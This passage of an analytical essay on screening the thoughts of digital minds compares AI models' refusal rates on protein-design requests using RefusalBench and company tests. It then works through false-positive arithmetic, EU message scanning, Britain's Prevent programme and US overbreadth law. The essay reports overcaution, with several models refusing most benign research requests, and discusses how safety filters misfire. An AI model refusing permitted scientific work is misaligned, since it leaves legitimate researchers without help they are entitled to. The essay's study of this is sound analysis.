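- In the borderline version, it comes from the bacterium that causes tuberculosis. Borderline targets come from organisms that laboratories must handle under strict containment, or that the World Health Organization lists as priority pathogens.
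- In the dual-use version, it is a bacterial toxin that the United States government controls. "Dual-use" means that the same knowledge could serve research or a weapon.

The task is the same within each set, so a difference in refusals should reflect how the model treats the target. The researchers sent each request to each model five times, and a panel of other language models classified the replies. A strict refusal is a reply that declines or deflects the task.

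Given identical requests, some models refused nearly all of them and others almost none. Strict refusal rates ranged from 0.1% for Meta's Llama 3.3 70B to 94.6% for Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6. Averaged over all the models, the rate rose with the risk, from 20.0% for benign targets to 33.6% for borderline and 41.8% for dual-use ones.

Weidener and colleagues use Youden's J to measure how well models tell risky dual-use requests from benign ones. J is the share of dual-use requests refused minus the share of benign requests refused. A model scores 1 if it refuses every dual-use request and no benign ones, and 0 if it refuses both equally often. Kimi refused 95.3% of the dual-use requests but also 91.5% of the benign ones, so its J is only 0.038. xAI's Grok 4.20 had the highest score, 0.787, but ranked seventh by overall refusals. A high refusal rate is therefore weak evidence that a model refuses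 the right requests.

### Whether refusing a dangerous subject is a success

J depends on which requests ought to be refused, and the main version here counts every refusal of a dual-use request as correct. That is questionable, because these requests keep a legitimate research context. For example, a protein that binds to a toxin could be the start of an antidote, so refusing a scientist who is developing one is a false positive. A model that refuses 100% of dual-use requests wrongly refuses all such scientists. Weidener and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark can't show whether refusals of riskier requests are warranted, and that experts would have to judge this.

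The researchers also wrote 15 requests that any well-designed model should refuse. Each explicitly aims to make something more harmful and has no defensive, diagnostic or medical purpose. They used these requests to calculate a second version of J, again subtracting the share of benign requests refused.

Neither version quite measures the difference between studying a harm and doing it, because both compare something dangerous with work on harmless human proteins. A closer measure would subtract the share of dual-use requests refused from the share of clearly harmful ones refused. The last column of this table makes that calculation from the published rates:

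| Model | Benign refused | Dual-use refused | Clearly harmful refused | J: dual-use minus benign | Clearly harmful minus dual-use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 81.7% | 100% | 0.787 | 0.183 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 32.9% | 100% | 100% | 0.671 | 0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 87.7% | 100% | 0.298 | 0.123 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 100% | 100% | 0.234 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 3.8% | 17.0% | 96.0% | 0.132 | 0.790 |
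| Nemotron 3 Super | 0.4% | 6.8% | 89.3% | 0.064 | 0.825 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 95.3% | 100% | 0.038 | 0.047 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0% | 0.4% | 1.3% | 0.004 | 0.009 |

The ranking changes almost completely. Grok is very good at telling a dangerous target from a harmless one, but its refusals depend largely on the subject, so it usually refuses both the scientist who studies the dangerous target and the person who wants to misuse it. Gemini and Nemotron mostly help the scientist and refuse the would-be misuser, and Gemini's refusals depend more on the stated aim.

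That is encouraging, since it means some existing systems respond to the difference between study and misuse. But only 15 of the requests were clearly harmful, and their purpose was spelled out. A real weapon-maker would leave it out or pretend to be a scientist, and Gemini might then help him. Gemini also gave hedged, incomplete answers to 64.3% of the dual-use requests, and Weidener and colleagues haven't yet examined whether these would help an attacker.

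A classifier that responds to aims would be much more useful if it could detect real intentions in a trace. But the historian's flagged episode may contain only chemistry, and a classifier trained on requests with explicit aims would then have no basis for judging the aim.

### Different classifiers catch different people

Anthropic's Claude models refused 43.8% of benign requests, compared with 12.9% for the other models. Weidener and colleagues found that 99.8% of the Claude refusals were attributed to safety policy, and they suspect a uniform filter rather than case-by-case reasoning by the model. In a smaller follow-up experiment, most Claude refusals came back marked as filtered content. Weidener and colleagues therefore attribute the result to the whole service a customer uses, and not necessarily to the model inside it. This makes the Claude figures more relevant to a rule on thought,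 because a separate filter is more like a predicate than a refusal by the model itself is.

The follow-up used 36 of the requests and four sets of background instructions, one of which said that the user was a credentialed biomedical researcher doing approved work. The two Claude models tested refused every borderline and dual-use request under all four sets. There is some reason to ignore a claim that anybody can type, but doing so leaves an honest researcher with no way to explain herself within the conversation.

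Even with harmless human proteins, the Claude models refused 10.1% of requests to predict a protein's structure and 83.6% of requests to design an enzyme. Weidener and colleagues think this difference reflects how directly somebody could use the answer. If so, some of the refusals may be deliberate. A company might reason that the skills for designing a harmless enzyme also help with designing a harmful one, and block both. Anthropic (2026) says on its Transparency Hub, which summarises its safety tests, that the safeguards on a later model, Claude Opus 5.5, limit biology research capabilities that could be used for good as well as harm. A filter built on that reasoning works as intended when it stops an innocent biologist. In that case, the problem is that the policy is too broad, and a more accurate classifier would enforce it more thoroughly.

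Other models refused different kinds of requests. GPT-5.5 refused 97% of requests to write code for analysing biological data, compared with 57% of requests to predict a structure. Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 refused about 48% of the coding requests but at least 70% of requests for most kinds of design work. Which scientists get refused therefore depends on which company's model they use. Today they can switch to another company, but in a society with one compulsory predicate they could not, and every update to the predicate might start blocking one profession's work and stop blocking another's.

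### Do more capable models make fewer of these mistakes?

Companies' own tests suggest that over-refusal has become rare. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, it reported that the model refused 0.23% of benign requests on sensitive topics, according to *Claude Opus 4.5 Model Card Alignment and Safety*. The figure was 0.05% for Sonnet 4.5 and 0.13% for the older Opus 4.1. Most of Opus 4.5's refusals involved chemical weapons, cybersecurity or human trafficking.

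RefusalBench puts the same model's benign refusal rate at 32.9%, more than 140 times Anthropic's figure. Both figures can be right, because Anthropic's test covers many sensitive topics, most of them far from weapons, while RefusalBench covers only protein research. RefusalBench also sent its requests through the public service, with its filters in place. An estimate of how often a rule on thought would misfire could therefore be near zero or near a third, depending on whose thoughts were counted, and a society's overall rate would be a poor guide to the rate for its biologists.

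The latest figures are similarly low. Anthropic reports that Claude Haiku 5.5, released in October 2026, refused one of 300 legitimate questions about elections and responded safely to all 300 harmful ones. Claude Opus 5.5 refused no benign requests in a test about disordered eating. In July, Anthropic said Claude Opus 5 had among the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model, and in June it reported very low rates for Claude Mythos 5. All these results come from Anthropic's tests of its own models, using questions it wrote.

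Computer security is a better comparison for weapons work, because defenders and attackers do many of the same things. Anthropic gave Haiku 5.5 61 forbidden requests, such as writing malware, and 61 permitted ones, such as testing a website for weaknesses, and ran each ten times. Haiku 5.5 refused 84.3% of the forbidden requests and helped with 98.9% of the permitted ones, compared with 66.6% and 88.7% for the earlier Haiku 4.5. Both error rates fell, so the newer model was better at telling the two groups apart, not just more cautious or more lenient.

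Some new models refuse more legitimate requests than the versions before them. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 was much more reliable than Sonnet 4.6 at refusing malicious security requests, but also refused more legitimate ones. In RefusalBench, Claude Opus 4.7 refused 76.6% of the benign requests, compared with 33.3% for Opus 4.6. It refused no additional dual-use requests, because Opus 4.6 had already refused them all. Applied Scientific Intelligence's *RefusalBench* leaderboard, which includes models tested after the paper, gives 57% for the next version, Opus 4.8, and shows MiniMax's model going from 6% to 21% between one version and the next. The newer results come from a partly different panel of judges, so small differences may not mean much.

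The evidence suggests that more capable models make far fewer of the mistakes that XSTest was designed to find, such as treating Call of Duty as real violence. They still refuse some harmless requests close to weapons and hacking, where the outcome depends heavily on how cautious a company decides to be. A company can be more cautious with a more capable model because a mistake could do more damage. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 gives this as the reason for a wider safety margin in the model's security filters, which will continue to block some benign uses. These filters produce fewer false positives than the ones on Fable 5 did at launch, but they are more likely to trigger than those on the less capable Opus 5.

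That comparison counts a blocked request as a false positive only if the filter was not meant to block it. Legitimate requests that fall inside the safety margin are therefore left out. An authority that reported errors this way could announce a falling false-positive rate while flagging as many innocent minds as before.

A legislature might apply the same reasoning to capability. A digital mind that is better at chemistry could do more harm if a violation of the weapons clause went undetected, so the legislature would want a wider safety margin for it. A historian might then be flagged for thinking about the laboratory's notebooks if it was skilled enough to work out what really happened, but not if it could barely follow them.

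## How many innocent minds would be flagged, and what would it cost them?

A predicate that almost never makes a mistake can still flag far more innocent people than guilty ones if real violations are even rarer than its mistakes. An innocent person who is flagged can't produce a compliance proof and has to clear herself some other way.

### The share of flags that are correct

Three quantities determine how many flags are correct:

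- The base rate, b, is the share of all episodes that are real violations.
- The sensitivity, s, is the share of real violations that the predicate flags.
- The false positive rate, f, is the share of legitimate episodes that it flags.

Suppose an authority checks N episodes. Of these, b × N are real violations, and the predicate flags s × b × N of them. The other (1 − b) × N are legitimate, and it flags f × (1 − b) × N of those. To get the share of flags that are correct, divide the correct flags by all the flags. N cancels out:

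share of flags that are correct = (s × b) / (s × b + f × (1 − b))

If violations are rare, 1 − b is nearly 1, so the result depends mostly on how b compares with f. The false positive rate is different from the share of flags that are wrong, though the two are easy to confuse. A predicate with a false positive rate of 0.001% can still be wrong in 99% of the cases it flags.

### A society of a billion digital persons

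No such society exists, so every number in this example is an assumption:

- There are a billion digital persons, all thinking at human speed.
- Each has 1,000 episodes per subjective day, meaning a day as she experiences it. That is about one a minute while she is awake.
- One episode in 10 million is a real violation.
- The predicate flags 99% of violations and one in every 100,000 legitimate episodes.

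Together they have a trillion episodes a day, of which 100,000 are violations. The predicate flags 99,000 of these, but it also flags 10 million legitimate episodes, so only about 1% of its flags are correct.

An innocent person has 365,000 episodes in a subjective year. Each has a 0.99999 chance of passing without a flag, so the chance that they all do is 0.99999^365,000, or about 0.026. She therefore has a 97% chance of at least one false alarm during the year, and on average she will have between three and four.

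A flag is still evidence of guilt, because it raises the probability that an episode was a violation from one in 10 million to about one in 100. An employer who learned of a flag would have more reason to worry, even though about 99 in 100 flagged episodes would be innocent.

The assumed base rate matters a great deal to the share of correct flags:

| Base rate | Violations caught per day | False alarms per day | Share of flags that are correct |
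|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 99 million | 10 million | 91% |
| 1 in 1 million | 990,000 | 10 million | 9% |
| 1 in 10 million | 99,000 | 10 million | 1% |
| 1 in 100 million | 9,900 | 10 million | 0.1% |

At a higher base rate, the authority catches more guilty minds but flags just as many innocent ones, because nearly all episodes in every row are legitimate.

The base rate of violations could differ widely between clauses. Designing a weapon of mass killing takes unusual skill, so violations of the weapons clause would probably be very rare. Cruelty to simulated people might be much more common, because it doesn't require malice. In Yudkowsky's example, one careless forecaster creates thousands of miserable simulated people. Most cruelty flags might then be correct, even if the cruelty test were no more accurate than the weapons test.

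Whether one false alarm per 100,000 legitimate episodes is realistic depends on how often people think about anything close to a forbidden subject. Suppose that one legitimate episode in 1,000 comes close, and that the predicate never flags the others. If it wrongly flags 0.23% of the close ones, the rate at which Claude Opus 4.5 refused benign requests in Anthropic's test, it makes about one false alarm per 435,000 legitimate episodes, fewer than the example assumes. If it wrongly flags 32.9% of them, the rate at which the same model refused harmless protein research in RefusalBench, it makes about one per 3,000, or about 330 million a day.

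Catching the last 1% of violations would hardly change the share of correct flags. For half the flags to be correct, the authority would have to cut the false positive rate a hundredfold, to about one in 10 million. It could run a larger, slower classifier on the flagged episodes only. If the second classifier clears 99% of the innocent episodes it sees and confirms 99% of the real violations, about 100,000 false alarms and 98,000 catches remain each day. A mind could still prove compliance without revealing its thoughts, by showing that at least one of the two classifiers cleared the episode. But the second classifier helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. If both mistake historians for weapon-makers, the larger one will confirm most of the smaller one's errors.

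### Minds that run a thousand times faster

A digital mind might run much faster than a human brain. At 1,000 times human speed, a subjective day takes 86 seconds and a subjective year takes less than nine hours. The share of correct flags and the number of false alarms per subjective year stay the same, but there are now 10 billion false alarms and 99 million correct flags every calendar day. An innocent person is flagged, on average, every 2.4 hours of real time.

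This matters most if humans review the flags. If each review takes ten minutes, the slower society needs about 210,000 reviewers working eight hours every day, and the faster one needs 210 million. A flagged person who keeps running during the review also waits about a week of her own time.

Digital reviewers could run at the same speed as the people they review, so 210,000 would again be enough, a small share of the workforce in a population of a billion. However, a reviewer who reads a torture scene has to imagine it, so the cruelty clause would flag her for doing her job. She would need an exemption, which would be very useful to a torturer.

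### When the false alarms fall on the same people

The 97% figure assumes that false alarms occur at random, but they would tend to fall on people whose work or history often brings them close to forbidden subjects, such as historians of chemical warfare and survivors of abuse.

In an extreme case, all 10 million daily false alarms fall on the same 10 million people, 1% of the population. Each of them is flagged every day, and the other 990 million are never flagged. The formula's result doesn't change, because it counts episodes, not people. But an innocent person's chance of a false alarm during the year falls from 97% to 1%, and anyone who has one can expect hundreds more.

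The 1% who are falsely flagged might have trouble getting anyone to believe them, because the other 99% have never had a flag and may conclude that innocent people don't get them. If nearly everybody had a few false alarms a year, people would know from experience that a flag is usually wrong, and most voters would have a reason to want a better predicate.

Officials could make the same mistake by calculating the odds as if false alarms struck at random. On that assumption, an innocent person would have about a 1 in 100 trillion chance of being flagged every day of a given week. An official who relied on that figure would treat a week of flags as proof of guilt, even though 10 million innocent people have exactly that record. Repeated flags add evidence only to the extent that their errors are independent.

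Wrongful flags may be less independent for digital minds than for humans. If the predicate wrongly flags an innocent thought, it will do so every time the mind repeats that thought exactly. And if a historian whose habits of thought set off the predicate makes a hundred copies of herself to search a hundred archives, the copies will share those habits and be wrongly flagged too.

### Scanning private messages in the European Union

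Some governments allow the screening of private communication on a very large scale, though they don't screen thoughts. The European Union lets online platforms scan users' messages for child sexual abuse material but doesn't require them to. That permission lapsed on 3 April 2026, and on 23 July the EU renewed it until April 2028, with an exemption for encrypted messaging services, according to CNA's *EU renews online child sex abuse detection powers*. In 2022 the European Commission proposed making scanning compulsory, a plan that became known as "Chat Control", and the EU is still working on longer-term rules.

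More than 800 scientists and researchers signed an open letter arguing that current systems can't reliably detect child sexual abuse material across hundreds of millions of users, according to Help Net Security's *EU Parliament backs extension of CSAM detection rules until 2027* (2026). The signatories expect high rates of both false positives and false negatives.

Their claim is hard to check against official figures. The Commission reviewed the scanning in *Implementation of Regulation (EU) 2021/1232* (2025). According to Patrick Breyer's *Chat control evaluation report*, the Commission acknowledges that "available data are insufficient" to judge whether the scanning is proportionate. Breyer also says the review reveals significant error rates and doesn't connect the scanning to convictions. He is a former member of the European Parliament who campaigns against the policy, so he has every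 reason to pick out the review's weakest points. Still, if he quotes it correctly, the EU has allowed this scanning since 2021 without collecting the data needed to work out how many people are wrongly flagged.

A society that checked thoughts could easily end up in the same position. To measure its predicate's false positive rate, it would need to know which flagged episodes were innocent, and compliance proofs hide all the unflagged ones. Missed violations would be even harder to measure, because a violation that the predicate clears comes with a valid proof.

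In March 2026 the European Parliament voted to limit the scanning to known material, or material that users and trusted organisations had flagged, and to people whom a judicial authority had reasonable grounds to suspect. Such targeting makes a larger share of flags correct because it raises the base rate among the people checked. Suppose that the authority in the worked example could identify a suspicious 1% of the population who commit half of all violations. Checking only them would reduce false alarms from 10 million a day to 100,000, and about a third of flags would be correct, but the authority would miss the other half of the violations. Suspicion also normally starts with something a person does, and a mind that tortures a simulated prisoner may behave well towards everyone else and so never be suspected.

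### Referrals under the Prevent programme

The British counter-terrorism programme Prevent is closer to a rule on thought in one way, because it covers people who might be drawn into terrorism, even if they have committed no crime. Teachers, doctors, relatives and others can refer someone to the police. If the police think the person is at risk of radicalisation, they pass the case to Channel, a panel of local agencies that can offer support such as mentoring or careers advice.

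Prevent, the UK's anti-terror programme, received 10,293 referrals involving 9,957 people in the year to September 2025, according to STV News' *Nearly 10,000 people referred to UK anti-terror programme in decade high*. That was the most since records began in 2015. Channel panels adopted 1,810 of the referrals (18%) as cases. The National Audit Office's *Stronger Home Office oversight needed as Prevent referrals hit record high* reports that the police assessed 78% of referrals as ineligible for Channel.

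That 78% is a share of the people referred to Prevent, so it isn't a false positive rate, which would be a share of all the innocent people in the country. Some of the ineligible referrals were not mistakes. The police usually decided that the person wasn't at risk of radicalisation, but they escalated some cases because the risk was already too high for Prevent. They also directed 61% of the people whose referrals they closed to other services, so the referrer may have noticed a real problem of a different kind.

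Prevent's 18% looks much better than the 1% in the worked example, partly because the referrer has usually met the person and seen something worrying. Prevent assesses only people who are referred, rather than testing everyone many times a day. The 9,957 people referred were roughly one in 6,000 of the population of England and Wales.

Prevent also has an easier standard to meet, because Channel adopts people it thinks would benefit from support. Nobody knows how many of them would otherwise have committed an attack, but if only those people counted, the share of correct flags would presumably be far below 18%. The National Audit Office considers it inherently difficult to prove that Prevent reduces terrorism, though it found evidence that the programme helps many of the people it supports.

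The referrals fall unevenly. Children aged 11 to 15 made up 36% of them, and officials recorded autism in 18% of the people referred, a much higher share than in the general population. That doesn't show the extra referrals were mistaken. Schools make many referrals, and they may be more likely than others to know about a diagnosis. But according to the Children's Commissioner for England, officials closed 79% of the 4,715 referrals of children between April 2024 and March 2025 without the child progressing through the programme.

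Prevent also misses people. Axel Rudakubana, who murdered three girls at a dance class in Southport in July 2024, had been referred three times. Officials closed his case each time because they saw no clear evidence of an extremist ideology, which often accompanies terrorist violence but didn't in his case. Referrals then rose by 39% in a year, which the Home Office thinks may partly reflect greater public awareness after the attack. A society that learned it had missed a terrible violation by a digital mind would probably also want a more sensitive predicate, which would flag more innocent minds close to the threshold.

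The National Audit Office found that the Home Office and the counter-terrorism police have no common view of when people who are fascinated by extreme violence but have no clear ideology should qualify for Channel support. Until they agree, they can't say which of these referrals are false alarms. The drafters of a predicate would have to settle when such a fascination counts before checking anyone.

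### Stopping a thought, or reviewing it afterwards

The harm a false alarm does to an innocent mind depends first on when the authority steps in. It could stop an episode as soon as the predicate detects a violation, or let the mind finish and review the episode later. For weapon design, a later review is usually good enough, as long as the mind can't send the design to anyone in the meantime. The historian could finish her reconstruction and then wait for permission to use it. But a later review would come too late to protect a victim inside the computation, so a cruelty clause puts pressure on the authority to stop the novelist halfway through her scene.

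Suppose the authority halts the novelist and restores her to her state a minute earlier. If her software is deterministic and nothing around her has changed, she will imagine the same scene and be flagged again. To keep this from repeating, somebody must tell her what happened, change her surroundings, or change her.

Telling a mind that it has been flagged leaves it free to decide what to think about next. Changing it without telling it is much more troubling. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (Bradley and Saad, 2025) imagines a company that creates Emma, an emulated human mind, and makes her safe by repeatedly altering her. When she starts to believe that humans should not dominate AI systems, the company deletes the belief. When it dislikes her choices, it erases her memory, adjusts her and tests her again. Bradley and Saad call this wrongful brainwashing because it bypasses the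 ways she normally forms beliefs.

An authority that silently edited minds to keep them from repeating a flagged thought would use the method used on Emma, though Emma is fictional and her treatment is far harsher than one false alarm. It would delete legitimate thoughts from innocent minds, and the people affected would not know they had anything to complain about.

An interruption can also come before a person has responded to her own thought. McCarthy-Jones draws on the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who distinguished the thoughts and impulses that arise in us from our later reflection on whether they fit our values. For Frankfurt, a creature that only acted on its impulses would not be a person. Someone who pictures pushing a stranger under a train and then recoils has reflected in this way. If the authority stops her at the picture, the record contains the violent image but not her rejection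 of it.

### Opening one's mind to clear oneself

Compliance proofs protect privacy very well for most episodes. For 99.999% of legitimate episodes in the worked example, the authority learns only that the predicate cleared them. Bradley and Saad argue that Emma's makers also wrong her by constantly monitoring her thoughts, which nobody would need to do in a society with compliance proofs.

The rest of the privacy loss falls on those who are falsely flagged. To clear herself, the historian has to show somebody the flagged episode of her trace. She may also have to show the earlier episodes that record her aim, and those may contain her opinion of her publisher, her worries about money and whatever else was on her mind.

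Some of what she reveals may be other people's private information. A clinician who has to explain why she imagined a patient attacking his wife would expose a trace full of the patient's secrets. The patient hasn't consented, and the wife may not know that the conversation took place.

McCarthy-Jones divides freedom of thought into the rights not to reveal one's thoughts, not to be penalized for them, and not to have them manipulated. Human rights law treats the freedom as absolute, though he notes that nobody has properly defined it. He would extend it to diaries and internet searches because people now do some of their thinking there. A trace is a far more complete record of thought than any diary. If the law protected traces absolutely, an authority couldn't force anyone to open one, even after a correct flag.

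Even if the authority instead said that opening one's trace was voluntary, the choice could be limited, as it is under Prevent. The Home Office's *Prevent Programme Factsheet* (2026) explains that a referral doesn't lead to a criminal record and nobody receives Channel support without consent, but if a person declines, the police manage any remaining risk. A digital person who refused to open her trace would likewise remain under suspicion, and she would hardly have a choice if she needed a compliance proof to keep her job or rent computing time.

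Clearing a flagged mind would not necessarily end the matter. The Week's *Prevent and the changing landscape of British extremism* describes agencies collecting detailed personal information about people referred to Prevent, sharing it, and keeping it for years or even decades. A leaked file on a digital mind could contain her thoughts in enough detail for somebody to run them again.

### Keeping away from nearby thoughts

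Most people would try to avoid false alarms, which means avoiding legitimate thoughts. Suppose the historian's work on chemistry sets off one false alarm for each day of work, and clearing herself takes another day. She loses half her working life, unless she studies wartime food rationing instead. If she likes both subjects equally, switching hardly hurts her, but her readers never find out how close the laboratory came to finishing its nerve agent.

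She might avoid the subject without noticing, as some people did in Eriksen and Kuethe's electric-shock experiment. Emma's makers use a stronger version of this technique, making her feel stress, anxiety or fear whenever she has an unwanted thought, until she stops having it. A society that penalised flagged episodes might unintentionally produce a milder form of the same conditioning.

Critics of Prevent accuse it of chilling free speech, according to The Week, but their accusation doesn't show how large the effect is. How much people would avoid is uncertain and would depend on how clearly they could see the rule's limits. With a hand-written predicate, the historian could learn exactly which steps to leave out. If the predicate were a neural network that nobody could interpret, she might avoid chemistry altogether.

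Avoidance would also make the predicate look better than it is. If every historian of chemical warfare switched to studying food rationing, false alarms would fall, and the authority could report that it was flagging fewer innocent people. Its report would not count the books on chemical warfare that went unwritten as a result.

A person can change her subject more easily than she can keep a particular thought out of her mind. To make sure that she isn't thinking about something, she has to remember what it is. The toy predicate T shows how badly this can go. A mind that reminds itself what T forbids might produce this trace:

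- avoid, person, cause, pain

T flags the reminder because it contains all three forbidden words close together. A more sophisticated predicate might recognise a reminder, but a detailed reminder of what the weapons clause forbids would still contain part of the forbidden procedure.

An emulated human forbidden to think about a subject would find it hard to put out of her mind, like a song stuck in her head. She would also have unwanted thoughts without any reminder, as most people do. Penalising her for them would give her a reason to watch for the next one, which would distract her from whatever she was doing. An AI system built differently might be able to switch a subject off without effort. The rule would then burden it less, but it could still lose useful knowledge along with the forbidden subject.

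### Blocking pain-like states

Some rules might go further and prevent a mind from entering certain states at all. A rule against suffering could block any state that resembles pain, including the thinker's own. But pain is useful. People born without the ability to feel it often injure themselves badly because nothing makes them stop. Even without a body to injure, a digital mind may need a signal that is hard to ignore when things are going wrong.

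A formal test for suffering that a program with three variables can meet would also flag a mind that notices a serious mistake in its work, wants to fix it, and knows that it wants to. That state may be difficult to separate from the suffering the rule is meant to forbid, and a mind that can never enter it may be worse at learning from its mistakes.

Blocking a mental state in an emulated brain could also impair other kinds of thought, because the same circuits probably contribute to many of them. Somebody who couldn't feel anything like distress might struggle to understand a friend's grief or to imagine how a cruel remark would feel. She might then be more likely to hurt people, including any she simulated.

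Designers might be able to replace pain with a warning that a mind reliably acts on and that serves the same purpose without hurting. Nobody knows whether this is possible for a mind as complex as a human's, and the answer may differ between emulations and other AI systems. If it is possible, the objection applies only to crude rules that block the useful part of pain along with the unpleasant part.

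Even a harmless-looking restriction needs some justification. Bradley and Saad argue that Emma's makers wrong her by stunting her. The makers limit her ability to improve herself or change her values, and they do so to keep her safe and useful, not for her own benefit. They also give her an aversion to reflecting on her values. Bradley and Saad's argument relies on the judgement that doing this to a human would be wrong. A supporter of a rule on thought can reply that the restriction protects other digital minds from torture, which is a better reason than making Emma a more useful product. That reply is fairly strong when the blocked mind would otherwise have hurt someone, but much weaker when the mind was only grieving.

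### Pausing and rerouting

A digital mind might tolerate false alarms far more easily than a human could. A human who is wrongly arrested loses a night's sleep and perhaps a job. If an authority pauses a digital mind, she experiences nothing until she is restarted. The authority could also have a copy of her do other work during the review, or give her extra computing time afterwards to make up for the delay.

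If each false alarm takes up one minute, the average innocent person in the worked example loses less than four minutes in a subjective year. The whole society, with a billion people, loses about 19 years of thinking time each day. If each false alarm takes up a full day, the society loses 10 million days of thinking every day, or 1% of all its thinking. Reducing the time lost to each false alarm could therefore matter as much as reducing the number of false alarms.

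A pause can harm a person even if she doesn't notice it, because her friends carry on without her and her deadlines don't move. If her friends run a thousand times faster than a human, a one-hour human review will take her away from them for about six weeks of their time. The authority could pause her friends too, but then they would also lose time because of her false alarm.

The copy that does other work creates a problem when the review ends, because two people then have a claim to the same job and the same marriage. Deleting one of them to resolve this could be a much greater wrong than the false alarm. Bradley and Saad count the routine deletion of Emma's copies among the wrongs done to her.

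Rerouting would avoid the delay by steering the mind to another line of thought. That might hardly matter to someone planning her lunch. But a novelist whose thoughts keep shifting from the prisoner's torture to his childhood can't write the torture scene, however smoothly the shift happens. She can at least complain or give up the book if she knows about the rerouting. Otherwise, the authority is manipulating her thoughts, and she may believe she has just lost interest.

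The reply works best for rare false alarms that a second, more accurate test can clear automatically. Nobody then has to read the trace, and the innocent person might lose only a few seconds. The reply is much weaker for the 1% who would be flagged every day because of what they study or what somebody once did to them. If a larger classifier still mistakes a survivor's memory for a new act of cruelty, she will have to let a stranger watch the memory, and she may have to do so again the next day.

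## How have courts treated laws on thought and expression that reach too far?

Human courts would recognise the survivor's complaint that the predicate, despite its good purpose, keeps flagging someone it has no reason to flag. No court has judged a law that tests a record of somebody's thinking, because human brains don't produce such a record. The closest cases concern what people say, read and keep at home. In some of these cases, American courts apply a doctrine called overbreadth, which lets even a guilty person challenge a law because of its effect on innocent people.

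### Attacking a law on other people's behalf

Officials at Los Angeles airport once drafted a rule so broad that it technically banned talking, writing and wearing campaign buttons there, according to FIRE, an American free-speech organisation. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor wrote for a unanimous Supreme Court that the rule purported to create a "First Amendment Free Zone", referring to the part of the US Constitution that protects freedom of speech.

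Few laws are that easy to condemn. More often, a law forbids many things that the state may punish and a few that it may not, and the person in court has done one of the punishable things. American judges normally won't consider his argument that the law could wrong somebody else. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Broadrick v. Oklahoma* (1973) explains that courts settle disputes between the parties in front of them and are not "roving commissions" that review the nation's laws.

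The Court makes an exception for free speech. It lets a person whose own speech the state could punish argue that the law will silence others, because the people a broad law harms most may never come to court. Someone who keeps quiet because of the law hasn't broken it, so nobody prosecutes her. If the person challenging the law wins, the state can't enforce it against anyone, including him, until a court or legislature narrows it. The Court accepts this because it thinks letting some punishable speech go unpunished does less harm than silencing people who have a right to speak.

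Some law professors don't accept that reasoning. R. George Wright argues that people who face a broad law usually change their tone, their audience or the place where they speak rather than fall silent. Richard Fallon would base the doctrine on the defendant's own right not to be judged under an invalid law, regardless of how the law affects others.

If a society of digital minds adopted the overbreadth doctrine, a mind caught torturing a simulated prisoner could challenge the cruelty clause by arguing that it also flags novelists. He would be an unsympathetic person to represent them, but a novelist who dropped her scene to avoid a flag would have no case to bring. She also has fewer ways to adjust than Wright's speakers do. She can't take her thoughts to a different audience, so she can only imagine the prisoner in less detail or not at all.

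### How much overreach is too much?

*Broadrick* concerned an Oklahoma law that restricted state employees' political activities. They couldn't collect money for a political purpose, join a party committee, run for paid office or take part in a campaign, though they could still vote and express their opinions privately. The state charged three employees with asking colleagues to work for their boss's re-election, and two of them with asking for money as well. The three conceded that Oklahoma could forbid this, but objected that the law also stopped other employees from wearing political buttons or displaying bumper stickers. The state board that enforced the law had read it that way.

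The challengers lost by five votes to four. The U.S. Supreme Court held that, especially where a law regulates conduct and not just speech, its overbreadth must "not only be real, but substantial as well", compared with everything the law may legitimately forbid. Oklahoma's law had many legitimate applications. The majority said the ban on buttons and stickers might be invalid, but courts could deal with that if the state ever punished someone under it.

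Justice William Brennan objected in dissent that the majority had upheld the law even though it assumed the law reached protected speech. A clerk who wanted a bumper sticker would have to leave it off or risk her job and hope to win in court. The majority's partial answer was that employees could ask the state board in advance what the law allowed. This would help a digital mind less, because she would have to describe a thought to ask whether she may think it, and a detailed enough description of a forbidden thought may itself trigger the predicate.

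Fifty years later, the U.S. Supreme Court described the test as a ratio in *United States v. Hansen* (2023). A court can strike down a whole law only if the law's improper applications are realistic and substantially out of proportion to its proper ones. If the ratio isn't "lopsided", courts handle the improper applications one at a time.

A society that checked thoughts could estimate such a ratio. In the example of a billion digital persons, the predicate made 10 million false alarms a day and caught 99,000 violations. That is about 100 wrongful flags for each correct one, which looks lopsided. But if one episode in 10,000 were a violation, the same predicate would make about ten correct flags for each wrongful one, and a court might let the rule stand. Whether a rule is substantially overbroad would then depend on how often other people break it, even though innocent people would face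 just as many false alarms in both societies.

American judges don't do this arithmetic, and neither opinion specifies what ratio is too high. Judges also weigh how much the protected speech matters. A count of wrongful flags leaves out everyone who stayed away from the subject to avoid being flagged, and the doctrine was designed to prevent that deterrent effect.

Under *Broadrick*, a court would also treat the clauses of a rule on thought differently, because the doctrine weakens as a law moves from "pure speech" towards harmful conduct. Working out how a nerve agent was made resembles reading or writing about it, so a court might be strict about a weapons clause. A cruelty clause is meant to stop a mind from hurting someone, which is clearly conduct. A court might therefore tolerate more false alarms from the cruelty clause, which would give the novelist less protection than the historian.

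### Private thoughts and missing victims

Two other American decisions bear more closely on thought. In *Why Is It Wrong To Punish Thought?*, the legal philosopher Gabriel Mendlow describes both as resting on a constitutional ban on mind control, even though neither of the laws at issue acted directly on anyone's mind.

In *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), the Supreme Court struck down a state law against possessing obscene material in private. Georgia had claimed a right to control the moral content of people's thoughts, and the Court said no government has that right. The law punished possession, but its purpose was to keep people from having certain thoughts. A rule that tested the thoughts themselves would pursue the same purpose more directly.

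*Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002) concerned a federal ban on sexual images in which an actor only appeared to be a minor. The Court had earlier upheld a ban on sexual images of real children because making them harms the children. As Mendlow explains, the Court found that when no child was involved, the case for a ban depended on what the images might do to a viewer's mind. The government argued that the images would encourage some viewers to commit crimes, but the Court replied that a mere tendency to encourage crime isn't a good enough reason to ban speech.

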